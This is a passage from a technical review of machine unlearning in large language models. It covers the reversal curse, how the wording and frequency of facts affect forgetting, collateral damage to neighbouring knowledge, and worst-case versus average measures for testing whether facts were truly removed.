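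The model memorized the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions. A larger model and up to 1,350 passes through the data didn't solve the problem. The model did best on birth dates, at 33%, probably because the date came straight after the name in every biography. When each person had five biographies with different wording and shuffled sentences, accuracy rose to 96.6%. Five differently worded biographies in a fixed order gave 41%, and five shuffled copies of the same sentences gave 70%, so the order of the facts mattered as well as the wording.

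To find where the model stored each attribute, Allen-Zhu and Li froze its main layers and trained a nearly linear classifier to predict the attributes from its final hidden layer at different points in a biography. When the model had trained on one biography per person, the classifier identified the employer nearly 100% of the time from the point just before the employer's name, but only about 2% of the time from earlier points. The model had apparently linked the employer to the preceding text, as if a certain birthday and university implied a job at Meta. When it had trained on five shuffled biographies per person, the classifier could predict all six attributes almost perfectly before any of them had appeared. In another test, the model received only a person's name, and the classifier's accuracy closely tracked the model's accuracy on questions. Training on varied texts had attached the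 attributes to the name, where a question about a person usually starts.

### Facts that work in only one direction

Paraphrasing doesn't help with every kind of question. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They wrote 30 paraphrases of each fact, all with the name and description in the same order. After training with the description first, the model named the right person from the description 96.7% of the time. After training with the name first, it could describe the person 50.0% of the time, but it never gave the right name from the description, and it assigned that name no higher probability than a random one.

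Models can reverse a fact when the original statement is in the prompt, so the failure concerns what they store during training. GPT-4 shows a similar failure with facts about real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This evidence is less direct because Berglund and colleagues couldn't check how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data.

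A reversed question must also have a single correct answer to be a fair test. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two parts of a statement doesn't always produce a valid inverse. A birth year can't identify Stephen King, because many people share it, whereas "73 seconds" can identify Challenger among the shuttles.

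### How the findings have held up

Allen-Zhu and Li report similar results with other architectures, with a billion-parameter model and with 20 million invented people. However, two of their experiments suggest the problem is less common in models trained on the web. When they added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, accuracy on people with only one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Mixing questions and answers into the initial training raised accuracy to 86.6%, even with one biography per person. Web text includes both varied accounts of well-documented people and question-answer pairs, so a large model can probably answer many questions about facts it has read in only one wording.

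The reversal curse has been more persistent under ordinary next-token training. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report that it remains even after trillions of tokens. They attribute this to Zipf's law, by which a few items are very common and most are rare, so much of what a model reads about a rare fact may state it in only one order. Also training on reversed text gave them much better results on reversal tasks. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes the failures to left-to-right prediction, because the models in its experiments did understand inverse relations. It reports that showing them both orders largely removed the gap.

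Other changes to training also help. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model trained to fill in missing text, was about 80% accurate on one reversal task, while Llama scored 0%. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), Ma, Huang and colleagues raised a one-billion-parameter model's score from near zero to 50% by changing its fine-tuning data.

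For unlearning, it matters whether a model that can answer in both directions has stored one fact or two. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to reconstruct sentences with some words hidden. On invented celebrities, this raised reversal accuracy from near zero to 86.4% for a BERT model and 45.0% for a Gemma model. Accuracy fell to 0% if training never required the model to predict the name. Even in the successful models, the internal activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a linear classifier detected no distinctive relationship between them. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store the two directions separately, though their test can't rule out a nonlinear connection.

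### What this predicts for unlearning

If a model stores the link from Challenger to 73 seconds separately from the link from 73 seconds to Challenger, unlearning from direct questions may remove the first and leave the second. This fits NPO's failure on reversed questions after training on the narrow Challenger set. JensUn's better result doesn't refute the idea, because that model had also stopped answering questions about the shuttle's other history, and suppressing a whole subject can affect both links.

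The tests are also harder to interpret when a model hadn't fully learned the facts, as with the RWKU questions that Phi-3 Mini couldn't answer even before unlearning. If a model answers 40 of 100 paraphrased questions before unlearning and 10 afterwards, unlearning has removed 30 of its 40 answers, or 75%. Counting all 90 questions it now fails would overstate this as 90%.

However, learning a fact in varied forms doesn't guarantee that forgetting it will generalize. A model may store a fact once and use it to answer many kinds of question, and unlearning may still block its use for only one kind. The effect of varied learning on forgetting therefore has to be measured.

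### Teaching the same facts in different ways

Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, tested this directly. They used two collections of invented facts. Eval-DU+ has 862 facts about the families and lives of 100 people, and TOFU+ is based on TOFU's 200 authors. One group of models learned each fact from a single description, such as "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father." A second group learned each fact from three descriptions, including "The father of Reid Perry is Richard Perry." Wu and colleagues then tried to remove 100 of the facts in Eval-DU+, or everything about two authors in TOFU+.

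They used gradient ascent and a method based on task vectors. The latter trains a copy of the model until it overfits the forget set, then moves the original parameters in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{\text{unlearn}} = \theta_{\text{original}} - \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{overfit}}-\theta_{\text{original}}),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. For each algorithm they tried three kinds of forget set, which contained the exact training texts, one new description of each fact, or several new descriptions.

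Their main test used descriptions that were absent from both fine-tuning and unlearning. They measured how probable the model found the right completion, then followed this score for target facts and retained facts as unlearning became stronger. Let $u$ and $r$ be the target and retained scores as fractions of their starting values. The trade-off measure is the area under the curve,

$$\text{Norm-AUC} = \int_0^1 r(u)\,du.$$

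The area is 0.5 if both kinds of knowledge disappear at the same rate ($r=u$), and 1 if the model loses the target facts and keeps everything else. The table shows the results on Eval-DU+ for the two models that differed most.

| Algorithm and forget set | Gemma2-2B, one wording learned | Gemma2-2B, three learned | Llama3-8B, one learned | Llama3-8B, three learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, exact texts | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
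| Gradient ascent, one new text | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Gradient ascent, several new texts | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Task vector, exact texts | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Task vector, one new text | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Task vector, several new texts | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.66 |

Wu and colleagues report that learning from several wordings gave equal or better results in 44 of 48 comparisons. But half of those comparisons use a second, unnormalized measure on the same runs, and that measure favors models that knew the facts better to begin with. For Llama3-8B, learning from several wordings lowered three of the six normalized scores. The choice of forget set made no clear difference to how often the extra wordings helped. Across all four combinations of model and dataset, they lowered the normalized score in two of eight comparisons when the forget set contained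 the exact training texts, one of eight when it contained one new description, and two of eight when it contained several. A forget set with several new descriptions usually worked better than one with a single new description, regardless of how the model had learned the facts.

All the scores are also well below 1. The ICLR version of the paper, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), gives a more concrete measure by reporting how much retained knowledge is left once the average probability of the target facts has fallen to 0.1. For Llama2-7B on Eval-DU+, the retained score was then between 0.14 and 0.22 when the model had learned the facts from one wording, and between 0.15 and 0.25 when it had learned them from three. The starting scores on new descriptions were about 0.47 and 0.68 respectively, so in every case the models had lost more than half of what they were supposed to keep. Teaching facts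 in several wordings made unlearning slightly more selective, but not enough to be useful.

The TOFU+ results need particular caution. After fine-tuning, Llama2-7B gave the training answers a probability of 0.99, but reworded questions and answers only 0.12 or 0.16. Wang and colleagues found roughly the same probabilities on their own rephrased questions for a model that had never seen the authors being asked about, so the TOFU+ curves may mostly measure how ordinary the phrasing is.

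### Extra wordings of the target make it harder to remove

The 2026 version also varies the wording of the target facts and the retained facts separately, which changes how to interpret the main result. The figures below are Norm-AUC averaged over both algorithms, with one or several new descriptions in the forget set.

| Model and data | One wording for all facts | Three for target facts only | Three for retained facts only | Three for all facts |
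|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, Eval-DU+ | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Gemma2-2B, Eval-DU+ | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4B, Eval-DU+ | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Llama2-7B, TOFU+ | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-4B, TOFU+ | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Learning the target facts in several wordings made them harder to remove. Doing the same for the retained facts protected them. When both had several wordings, the protection slightly outweighed the added difficulty. GradDiff gave the same pattern on both datasets.

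Wu and colleagues suggest that varied wording leads the model to store facts in a more structured way, which helps unlearning algorithms target them. The separate comparisons don't support this very well, since a more structured target should have been easier to remove when only the target had extra wordings. A simpler explanation is that facts survive unlearning better when the model has trained on them more. The models made the same number of passes through the data in each condition, so a fact with three descriptions also appeared three times as often. Repeating one description three times would separate the effect of variety from that of repetition, but the experiments don't include this.

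### One fact from a text that carries many

Real documents rarely state one fact at a time. Wu and colleagues therefore taught models the same facts in paragraphs that each summarized one person's life and family, with three versions of every paragraph. They then tried to remove individual facts while keeping the rest. In one further test, they removed everything about ten people. In another, they taught the facts in paragraphs that gave each fact its own sentence. The table again shows average Norm-AUC on Eval-DU+.

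| Model | Single facts, learned separately | Single facts, learned in mixed paragraphs | All facts about ten people | Single facts, each with its own sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

In mixed paragraphs, gradient ascent and task vectors removed the target facts and their neighbours at nearly the same rate. The forget sets contained new descriptions of single facts, so the neighbours can't have been lost simply because the forget texts also mentioned them. Allen-Zhu and Li's probes suggest this happened because varied biographies attach all of a person's attributes to the name. This makes each attribute easy to retrieve but may also make it hard to change one without affecting the others.

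Giving each fact its own sentence reversed nearly all of the loss for Llama2-7B, but much less of it for Qwen3-4B. The sentences also repeated people's names more often, so separating the facts wasn't the only change. Most accounts of the Challenger disaster that give the 73 seconds probably also discuss the crew or the O-ring, so these algorithms would struggle to remove that fact alone.

### Frequent facts

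In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) provide more evidence that facts are harder to unlearn when a model has seen them more often. They trained small GPT-2 models on 10,000 invented biographies, some of which appeared ten times as often as the rest. They then used only questions to make the models unlearn facts, and checked whether the models could still complete sentences from the biographies, so the experiment also tests whether forgetting carries over to another format.

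In the smallest model, gradient ascent reduced accuracy on questions about employers to below 20%, whether a person's biography had appeared often or rarely in training. But forgetting carried over less to the frequent biographies, which the model still completed with about 20 points higher accuracy than the infrequent ones. SimNPO had a similar effect. In larger models, the gap between questions and biographies widened. The effect of refusal training didn't depend on frequency, but only because it barely affected the biographies. The models learned to answer questions with "I don't know" and still completed the biographies with at least 98% accuracy.

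Krishnan and colleagues then tested facts that OLMo-7B had learned in pretraining. Its training corpus is public, so they could count how often the two parts of a fact, such as a country and its capital, appeared near each other. They compared groups of facts whose typical counts differed by a factor of at least 100. For a similar loss of general ability, the frequent facts were harder to suppress in paraphrased questions. Where the model stopped giving these facts, it still scored at least 99% on a true-or-false version of the questions.

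Besides appearing more often, well-known capitals and books have more connections to other things the model knows, which may help it recognize a correct pair. The experiment with invented biographies avoids that problem, but its extra copies used newly chosen templates, so the frequent facts also appeared in more wordings. Like Wu and colleagues' results, it shows that more exposure in more forms protects a fact, but not whether the amount or the variety of exposure matters more.

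### How far this applies to pretrained models

The most practical objection to this view is that developers can't change how a model learned a fact in pretraining. Teaching the model more wordings of the fact just before unlearning would probably make matters worse, judging by the separate comparisons. The advice is more useful to a company that fine-tunes a model on its own records. The company could write several descriptions of what the model should keep and put sensitive details in separate sentences, but it would have to guess which details people will later ask it to remove. Wu and colleagues note that some celebrities may object to a model knowing about their families, while others may want it to.

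Experiments with fine-tuned facts also may not predict results for pretrained ones. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, argues that facts added by fine-tuning are relatively isolated, so reversing the fine-tuning may be an easy way to remove them. Real facts appear in the training corpus in many forms, which nobody has controlled or counted. Singh and colleagues chose the Challenger disaster for their benchmark partly because niche subjects like it have fewer connections in the corpus than very famous ones like Harry Potter. Worst-case rates may therefore be higher for better-known subjects than the low rates found on Challenger.

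The variety of real text also weakens the original argument that models learn facts in a form tied to particular wordings or orderings. A model trained on thousands of differently worded accounts of the disaster has probably learned the 73 seconds well enough to answer most paraphrased questions about it. If it still answers a paraphrase correctly after unlearning, the reason is unlikely to be that it learned the fact only in certain wordings. The argument is stronger for reversed questions, since many accounts may state a fact in the same order even when their wording differs.

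## The view that forgetting already reaches too far

Most of the evidence so far concerns facts that survive unlearning. Other researchers worry more about models losing facts that nobody asked to remove. For example, Xiao, Li and colleagues make retention the primary objective and forgetting an auxiliary one in *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem*.

### The argument for narrow removal

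A request to delete data covers particular texts, and by the classical standard, which *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) also uses, the unlearned model should approximate one retrained without those texts. Unlearning one web page about the Challenger disaster therefore removes too much if the model can no longer give the year of Challenger's first flight, when other pages in the training data state it.

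The knowledge lost outside the forget set is usually lawful and often useful. A developer who removes knowledge of bioweapons has no reason to stop the model from explaining vaccines to a student. The model has also learned far more than the developer wants to remove. Suppose it has learned a million facts and the developer wants to remove 25. If unlearning also destroys 1% of the rest, the model loses about 10,000 other facts, or 400 for each one the developer meant to remove.

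Peleg and colleagues add the political concern that companies could use unlearning to delete information that is merely inconvenient to them. Narrower methods wouldn't prevent this and might make such deletions harder to notice.

The comparison with a retrained model has limits, because retraining can also weaken knowledge of related subjects and can leave a well-known target fact in place. The argument is stronger if it is based on subject matter, so that unlearning should remove the target fact however it is worded and leave other facts intact.

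Even that may be too strict for hazardous knowledge, where developers want to remove a whole cluster of related facts. For such cases, *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the loss should be large close to the target and small far from it, but does not specify how quickly it should fall in between.

### Facts about the same shuttle and its neighbours

The damage varied with the kind of question in Peleg and colleagues' narrow training on the Challenger disaster, where the retain examples covered only closely related topics. The test used new questions, and all figures are percentages of correct answers.

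| Method | Other facts about the shuttle | Closely related topics | More distant topics | Same syntax | Same words | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 44.0 | 36.0 | 47.6 | 36.0 | 70.0 | 86.0 |
| GradDiff | 0.0 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 6.0 | 42.0 | 64.0 |
| NPO | 16.0 | 20.8 | 38.0 | 26.0 | 58.0 | 85.0 |
| PDU | 12.0 | 24.0 | 34.0 | 20.0 | 64.0 | 87.0 |
| JensUn | 0.0 | 36.0 | 43.2 | 24.0 | 64.0 | 88.0 |
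| RMU | 0.0 | 37.6 | 44.8 | 34.0 | 56.0 | 84.0 |
| JensUn++ | 0.0 | 32.0 | 43.2 | 36.0 | 70.0 | 87.0 |

Every method reduced accuracy most on the shuttle's other history, from 44% to between 0 and 16%. GradDiff, NPO and PDU also cut accuracy on closely related topics, such as Columbia, by between a third and nearly two thirds, while JensUn and RMU did not reduce it.

GradDiff, NPO and PDU train the model to give the answers in the retain set, whereas the other three methods keep its predictions or activations close to the original ones. Training on the answers can also hide the damage from a developer who tests the model only on the retain questions used in training. After NPO, accuracy on those questions rose from 27.7% to 76.5%, but accuracy on new questions about the same topics fell from 36.0% to 20.8%.

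The "same words" column covers unrelated uses of words from the forget set, as in a question about the depth of the Challenger Deep, part of an ocean trench. RMU's sensitivity to the capitalized name explains why it erased the model's knowledge of the shuttle's history but did almost no harm to its knowledge of other space missions. When asked which letter is the first to appear twice in "Challenger", the original model correctly answered L. After RMU, the model repeated the word "Answer", and after JensUn it answered that "Challenger" has no double L.

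### Questions with the same syntax

Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, tested whether shared syntax matters more than a shared subject. They made Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget 150 question-answer pairs about ten famous people, then measured the damage to three groups of neighbours. If the forget set asks when J. K. Rowling was born, the groups might contain these questions:

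- about a linked person: what was Emma Watson's first lead role?
- about someone in the same profession: on which river did Mark Twain work as a steamboat pilot?
- with the same syntax: when was Nelson Mandela born?

Chang and Lee measured syntactic similarity by replacing names, dates and titles with a placeholder and comparing the questions by edit distance. The same-syntax group had a similarity of at least 0.75 to forget questions, and the other two groups had at most 0.4. They scored answers by averaging ROUGE, answer probability, similarity in meaning and factual agreement with the reference. They tuned the four methods to produce about the same amount of forgetting and used no retain examples at this stage. The table gives the share of the original score that each group lost.

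| Method | Linked people | Same profession | Same syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 43% | 51% |
| NPO | 43% | 43% | 52% |
| Refusal training | 72% | 74% | 77% |
| DPO | 76% | 70% | 82% |

The same-syntax group lost the most under every method, but the other groups, which shared neither syntax nor people with the forget set, still lost at least 42%. Shared syntax adds about nine points to the damage from gradient ascent, and most of that damage would have happened without it.

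The evidence from TOFU is weaker than Chang and Lee suggest. They report that scores fell most on the same-syntax group there too, but their detailed results show otherwise. With gradient ascent, scores fell 42% on questions about other authors and 35% on same-syntax questions. Refusal training and DPO also lowered scores more on questions about other authors, and NPO showed no real difference. The table may have two columns swapped. Each group also has only 34 questions.

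Chang and Lee next paraphrased the questions about real people so that they no longer resembled the forget set. If syntax alone caused the extra damage, this should have removed it. But the group whose original questions shared the forget set's syntax still lost more, 56% compared with 49% under gradient ascent. A paraphrase of "When was Nelson Mandela born?" still asks for a date of birth, so unlearning may have damaged the model's ability to recall birth dates in general. Yoon and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments have the same problem.

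In another test, Chang and Lee kept the syntax and changed the kind of subject. If similarity of subject drove the damage, questions about people should have suffered most, because the forget set was about people. After gradient ascent, the model lost 51% of its score on questions about people, and between 79% and 84% on questions about companies, products, creative works and fictional characters. This counts against subject similarity as the main cause, but the model also scored lower on the other subjects before unlearning. The reported scores for gradient ascent and NPO are identical in all four of the other categories, which may be a copying error.

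They also found that gradients grew faster during unlearning on same-syntax questions than on other questions. This is only indirect evidence, because they measured the size of each gradient, and under the first-order rule the harm also depends on its direction.

### Damage by distance

Chang and Lee compare a few kinds of neighbour, while Rinberg and colleagues measure the damage at a thousand distances from a topic. Rinberg's team began with the biology questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons. They used Claude to extract 584 topics from these questions, including anthrax. For each topic, they searched English Wikipedia for the 1,000 closest articles and had Claude write five multiple-choice questions about each one.

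Let $U(\theta,c)$ be a model's accuracy on concept $c$, with $\theta$ the original model and $\theta'$ the unlearned one. The ripple effect at distance $x$ from the target is the average loss over all concepts at that distance:

$$\mathcal{R}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{c':\,d(c,c')=x}\big[U(\theta,c')-U(\theta',c')\big].$$

The distance $d$ comes either from the similarity of the articles' vector representations or from their rank in the search. For the influenza B virus, the ten nearest articles include some on other flu viruses, and those ranked 250 to 500 include one on herd immunity. Beyond rank 500, the articles are mostly unrelated, such as one on the database software Berkeley DB.

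All eight methods reduced Llama 3 8B's accuracy most on topics near the target, and for nearly all of them accuracy recovered on more distant topics. GradDiff and TAR, which trains a model to resist later fine-tuning, caused large losses at every distance. RR and PB&J, which both alter hidden activations, left accuracy on distant topics close to the original. ELM, which trains the model to imitate one that doesn't know the subject, caused losses that shrank gradually with distance.

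The unlearning method seems to matter more than the base model, since ELM's curve was nearly the same on four base models and RMU's was nearly the same on two. The stopping point also matters, because RMU's damage grew steadily during training, while ELM's accuracy dropped sharply and then partly recovered.

Accuracy fell much further on the original WMDP questions than on new questions about the nearest topics. Rinberg and colleagues take this as evidence that unlearning suppresses particular phrasings. But RMU trains on biomedical papers, not the WMDP questions, so the model can't have learned to react to their exact wording. The difference may instead come from content, since the WMDP questions cover specialized hazards and the new ones draw on general encyclopedia articles.

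Another weakness of the new questions is that the correct answer is B or C for 82% of them. A damaged model that always answered C would score 44%, and one that always answered A would score 10%. A change in which letter the model tends to output could therefore be mistaken for a change in its knowledge.

### Losses that standard benchmarks miss

Developers often check for side effects with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general academic knowledge. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, generated harmless questions in two ways, looking for ones that a model answers well before unlearning and badly afterwards.

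A language model wrote the adjacent questions by using keywords from the forget set in harmless contexts. If a forget example describes mixing two chemicals to make a bomb, an adjacent question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. For the searched questions, Ko and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train another model to find valid questions that the unlearned model answered badly. They then removed any question that the forget set could help answer. A judge scored each answer from 1 to 10, and the table gives the share of answers with the lowest score.

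| Method | Adjacent questions | Searched questions | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues' method | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5% | 51.2% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5% | 51.6% |
| NPO with a retain term | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5% | 53.6% |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5% | 57.4% |

Before unlearning, no adjacent question and at most 1% of the searched ones received the lowest score. The percentages for searched questions are a poor measure of how common the damage is, because the search kept only questions on which the unlearned model had failed completely, but they do show that such failures are easy to find. The adjacent questions were chosen independently of the unlearned model's answers, so they give a fairer estimate, which is still very high. After RMU, for example, the model couldn't give a coherent answer about how virology relates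 to medicine and other sciences.

The damage did show up on at least one standard benchmark. Yao and colleagues' method lowered the model's score from 6.7 to 5.1 on MT-Bench, which scores open-ended conversation out of 10. Multiple-choice tests may be less sensitive because a model can still select a correct answer that it can no longer generate.

Peleg and colleagues' results also support this view. After GradDiff removed four topics from the small Ministral model, the model scored 65.6% on MMLU, compared with 65.3% before, but its accuracy on open questions about distant topics that training had not covered fell from 58.8% to 38.6%. In *RA$^2$* (2026), using fewer anchors, the reference points its method relies on, reduced a score for knowledge near the forget set from 41.8 to 37.0, with almost no change in MMLU.

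### Why both failures occur together

After narrow training with RMU, the model still revealed each target fact in response to at least one question, but it answered no questions about the shuttle's other history correctly. A single cause can explain both the incomplete forgetting of the target facts and the unintended loss of other knowledge.

Adding one term to the earlier toy example shows this. Let the score for a trained Challenger question be $f+n+w$, where $f$ comes from the fact, $n$ from the name "Challenger" and $w$ from the wording. If unlearning lowers the total by 9 points, split equally among the three terms, other questions lose the following amounts.

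| Question | Terms involved | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| The trained question about the 73 seconds | $f+n+w$ | 9 |
| A paraphrase that names Challenger | $f+n$ | 6 |
| An indirect question about the 73 seconds | $f$ | 3 |
| The year of Challenger's first flight | $n$ | 3 |
| Usain Bolt's time over 100 metres | $w$ | 3 |

The model should forget the answer to the indirect question and retain the answers to the other two, but the scores for all three fall by exactly the same amount. Training harder doesn't help, because it lowers all three together. Adding paraphrases to the forget set reduces the role of $w$, but if every paraphrase names Challenger, $n$ falls as before.

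In this picture, RMU's updates went almost entirely into $n$. The name questions that Yoon and colleagues studied are closer to the opposite case, where the updates went mainly into $w$, which would explain why varying the wording of the forget set improved both forgetting and retention.

Longer texts contain even more shared material, such as pronouns, prepositions and common nouns. *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) reports that unlearning only selected tokens preserves much more of what the model should retain. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (Koh, Baek and colleagues, 2026) selects tokens by entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token, because informative tokens tend to have higher entropy than structural ones.

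Under-forgetting and over-forgetting don't always occur together, though. After narrow training, few target facts remained available, but only because JensUn suppressed everything about the shuttle.

### Sharpening the boundary with matched examples

Supporters of better training data reply that the developer should protect whatever the target shares with other facts. In the toy example, questions about Challenger's first flight and Usain Bolt in the retain set would keep $n$ and $w$ fixed, so the whole fall of 9 would come from $f$ and also apply to the indirect question.

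Training on SUITE's broad set, which includes such questions, reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. Removing four topics from Ministral lowered accuracy on other facts about the same subjects from 38.7% to 29.3% with JensUn++ and to 12.0% with GradDiff. Across three models, JensUn++ lost 2.7 to 9.4 percentage points on these facts, the largest gap in any of its retain categories. Peleg and colleagues conclude that closing this gap needs further research.

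Chang and Lee tested which retain examples work best. The table shows results for gradient ascent with a retain term that keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones. The models forgot nearly the same amount in each run, so the comparison is reasonably fair. Scores range from 0 to 1.

| Retain examples used in training | Linked people | Same profession | Same syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
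| Model before unlearning | 0.712 | 0.727 | 0.770 |
| None | 0.411 | 0.415 | 0.375 |
| Linked people | 0.315 | 0.313 | 0.280 |
| Same profession | 0.408 | 0.287 | 0.384 |
| Same syntax | 0.481 | 0.484 | 0.463 |

Same-syntax examples gave the best results on all three kinds of question, including those with different syntax. They still recovered only 0.088 of the 0.395 drop in the same-syntax score. Training the model on the retain answers instead raised that score to 0.535, but that model had also forgotten less of the forget set. With NPO, training on the retain answers made almost no difference.

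Some results are hard to explain. For example, the model did worse on linked people when unlearning included retain examples about linked people than when it included no retain examples. Chang and Lee chose the learning rate and training length separately for each run to equalize forgetting, so these settings may account for part of the differences in results.

*From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) also found modest gains from using retain examples about neighbouring subjects instead of general Wikipedia text. The average score on neighbours rose from 0.564 to 0.584 with one retain loss and from 0.603 to 0.616 with another. Using more examples of general text may not help. When *RA$^2$* used 25 distinct Wikipedia examples instead of 500, repeating them to keep the amount of training equal, the score near the forget set rose from 41.8 to 51.8.

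Some researchers change how training combines the two goals. Xiao and colleagues' method, SAGO, combines the forget and retain gradients so that the result never points against the retain gradient. By the first-order rule, a sufficiently small step in that direction can't raise the average loss on the retain examples. The guarantee doesn't extend to facts outside the retain set, where Ko and colleagues found most of the damage. *Machine Unlearning Under Retain–Forget Entanglement* describes a two-phase method. The first phase raises the forget loss while protecting less related examples, and the second tries to limit the harm to closely related ones.

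Another remedy is to find the harmless questions that the unlearned model fails and add them to the retain data. Ko and colleagues tried this after unlearning with Yao and colleagues' method. Fine-tuning on those questions restored the model's answers to the adjacent ones but also brought back harmful content. When they trained the model to match the original model's predictions on the harmless questions, the share of harmful replies to the forget set rose from 0 to 90%. Training on the answers themselves raised it to only 10%, but a new search then found many more failures.

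They also repeated the unlearning from the start, each time with newly found failures in the retain set. Harmful replies stayed at zero. The share of adjacent questions with the lowest score fell from 38.5% to 8.1% in the first round, rose to 65.2% in the second, and fell to 27.6% in the third. The first-round improvement is less impressive because 100 of the 161 adjacent test questions were in the retain set. Those 100 were also in the retain set in the second round, but they did not prevent the results from getting worse.

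Building a detailed retain set also takes time, and *CURaTE* (2026) argues that this delays the response to a deletion request. The dataset in *Opt-Out* (2024), which covers 20 well-known subjects and 144 neighbours, has 90,954 retain examples and 15,651 forget examples, a ratio of nearly six to one. Even with a retain set that large, a developer still has to guess which neighbours unlearning will damage.

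## How to test whether forgetting has generalized

The five views lead researchers to ask for different evidence. Those who think that unlearning only suppresses wordings won't accept a model's failure to answer questions as proof that a fact is gone, and will want to know whether fine-tuning brings it back. Supporters of broader forget sets or better objectives can use ordinary questions, as long as these differ from the training examples. Those who stress how the model learned a fact want to see the model's answers from before unlearning as well as after. Researchers who worry about over-forgetting won't count a low score on the forgotten material as success until they know what else the model has lost.

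### How a good score can be wrong

The simplest mistake is to test a model on the questions used to train it. In the narrow Challenger experiment, the accuracy of the model trained with NPO nearly tripled on the retain questions used in training but fell on new questions about the same topics. Similarly, a model that no longer gives the original answer to a forget question from training may have learned only to avoid that answer to that question.

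ROUGE, whose faults the first section described, is another poor measure, although TOFU, RWKU and several other benchmarks use it. Singh and colleagues replaced it with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which grades whether each reply is correct, given the question and the reference answer. Across 360 replies, Gemini's grades agreed closely with the judgments of six people, while ROUGE agreed poorly. This may somewhat overstate the agreement between Gemini and people, because the six saw each of its grades before saying whether it was right. On RWKU, replacing ROUGE with Gemini also changed the ranking of unlearning methods.

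A test that samples one answer per question can miss a fact that the model still gives occasionally. Suppose that after unlearning the model answers "73 seconds" 10% of the time and refuses otherwise. A test that always takes the most probable reply will never detect the fact, but a user who asks ten times has a 65% chance of seeing it, since $1-0.9^{10}\approx 0.65$. Even tests with many wordings may take only one answer to each. Singh and colleagues, for example, asked 400 retain questions in ten wordings each and collected 4,000 replies, one for each wording of each question.

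A broken model can also get a perfect forget score. In Singh and colleagues' tests, a model unlearned with gradient ascent produced none of the target facts, but it answered none of the retain questions either. It scored 23.4% on MMLU, where guessing gives about 25%. Gradient ascent had the same forget rate as JensUn, even though JensUn kept most of the model's other knowledge.

### Why averages hide leaks

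Suppose a test has $N$ target facts and $m$ probes for each. Let $z_{ij}$ be 1 if probe $j$ brings out fact $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. There are two obvious ways to combine the results:

$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{Nm}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{m} z_{ij}, \qquad \text{worst case} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j z_{ij}.$$

The worst case suits a person who wants private information removed, because anyone looking for that information needs only one successful question.

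The two measures can be far apart. If each of 15 independent probes reveals a fact 5% of the time, the average is 5%, but the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{15} = 1-0.463 \approx 54\%.$$

Real probes are correlated, since a model that answers one paraphrase will probably answer a similar one. Models with the same 5% average can therefore have very different worst cases.

| How the leaks are spread over 15 probes | Average | Worst case |
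|---|---|---|
| 5% of facts come out on every probe | 5% | 5% |
| 10% of facts come out on about half the probes | 5% | 10% |
| Every fact has an independent 5% chance on each probe | 5% | 54% |
| 75% of facts come out on exactly one probe | 5% | 75% |

Singh and colleagues tested unlearning with 15 paraphrases of each forget question. Three small language models wrote five each, and a fourth wrote the paraphrases used in training. The researchers asked every question on its own and again after three retain questions with their answers. Seeing these plain answers makes the model being tested more likely to answer the next question instead of refusing.

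The worst-case measure raised accuracy on the forget set by up to 43% for unlearned models and by 31% for the original model, compared with asking each question once. Some of the extra leaks therefore reflect knowledge that a single question would have missed even before unlearning, so the original model needs the same test.

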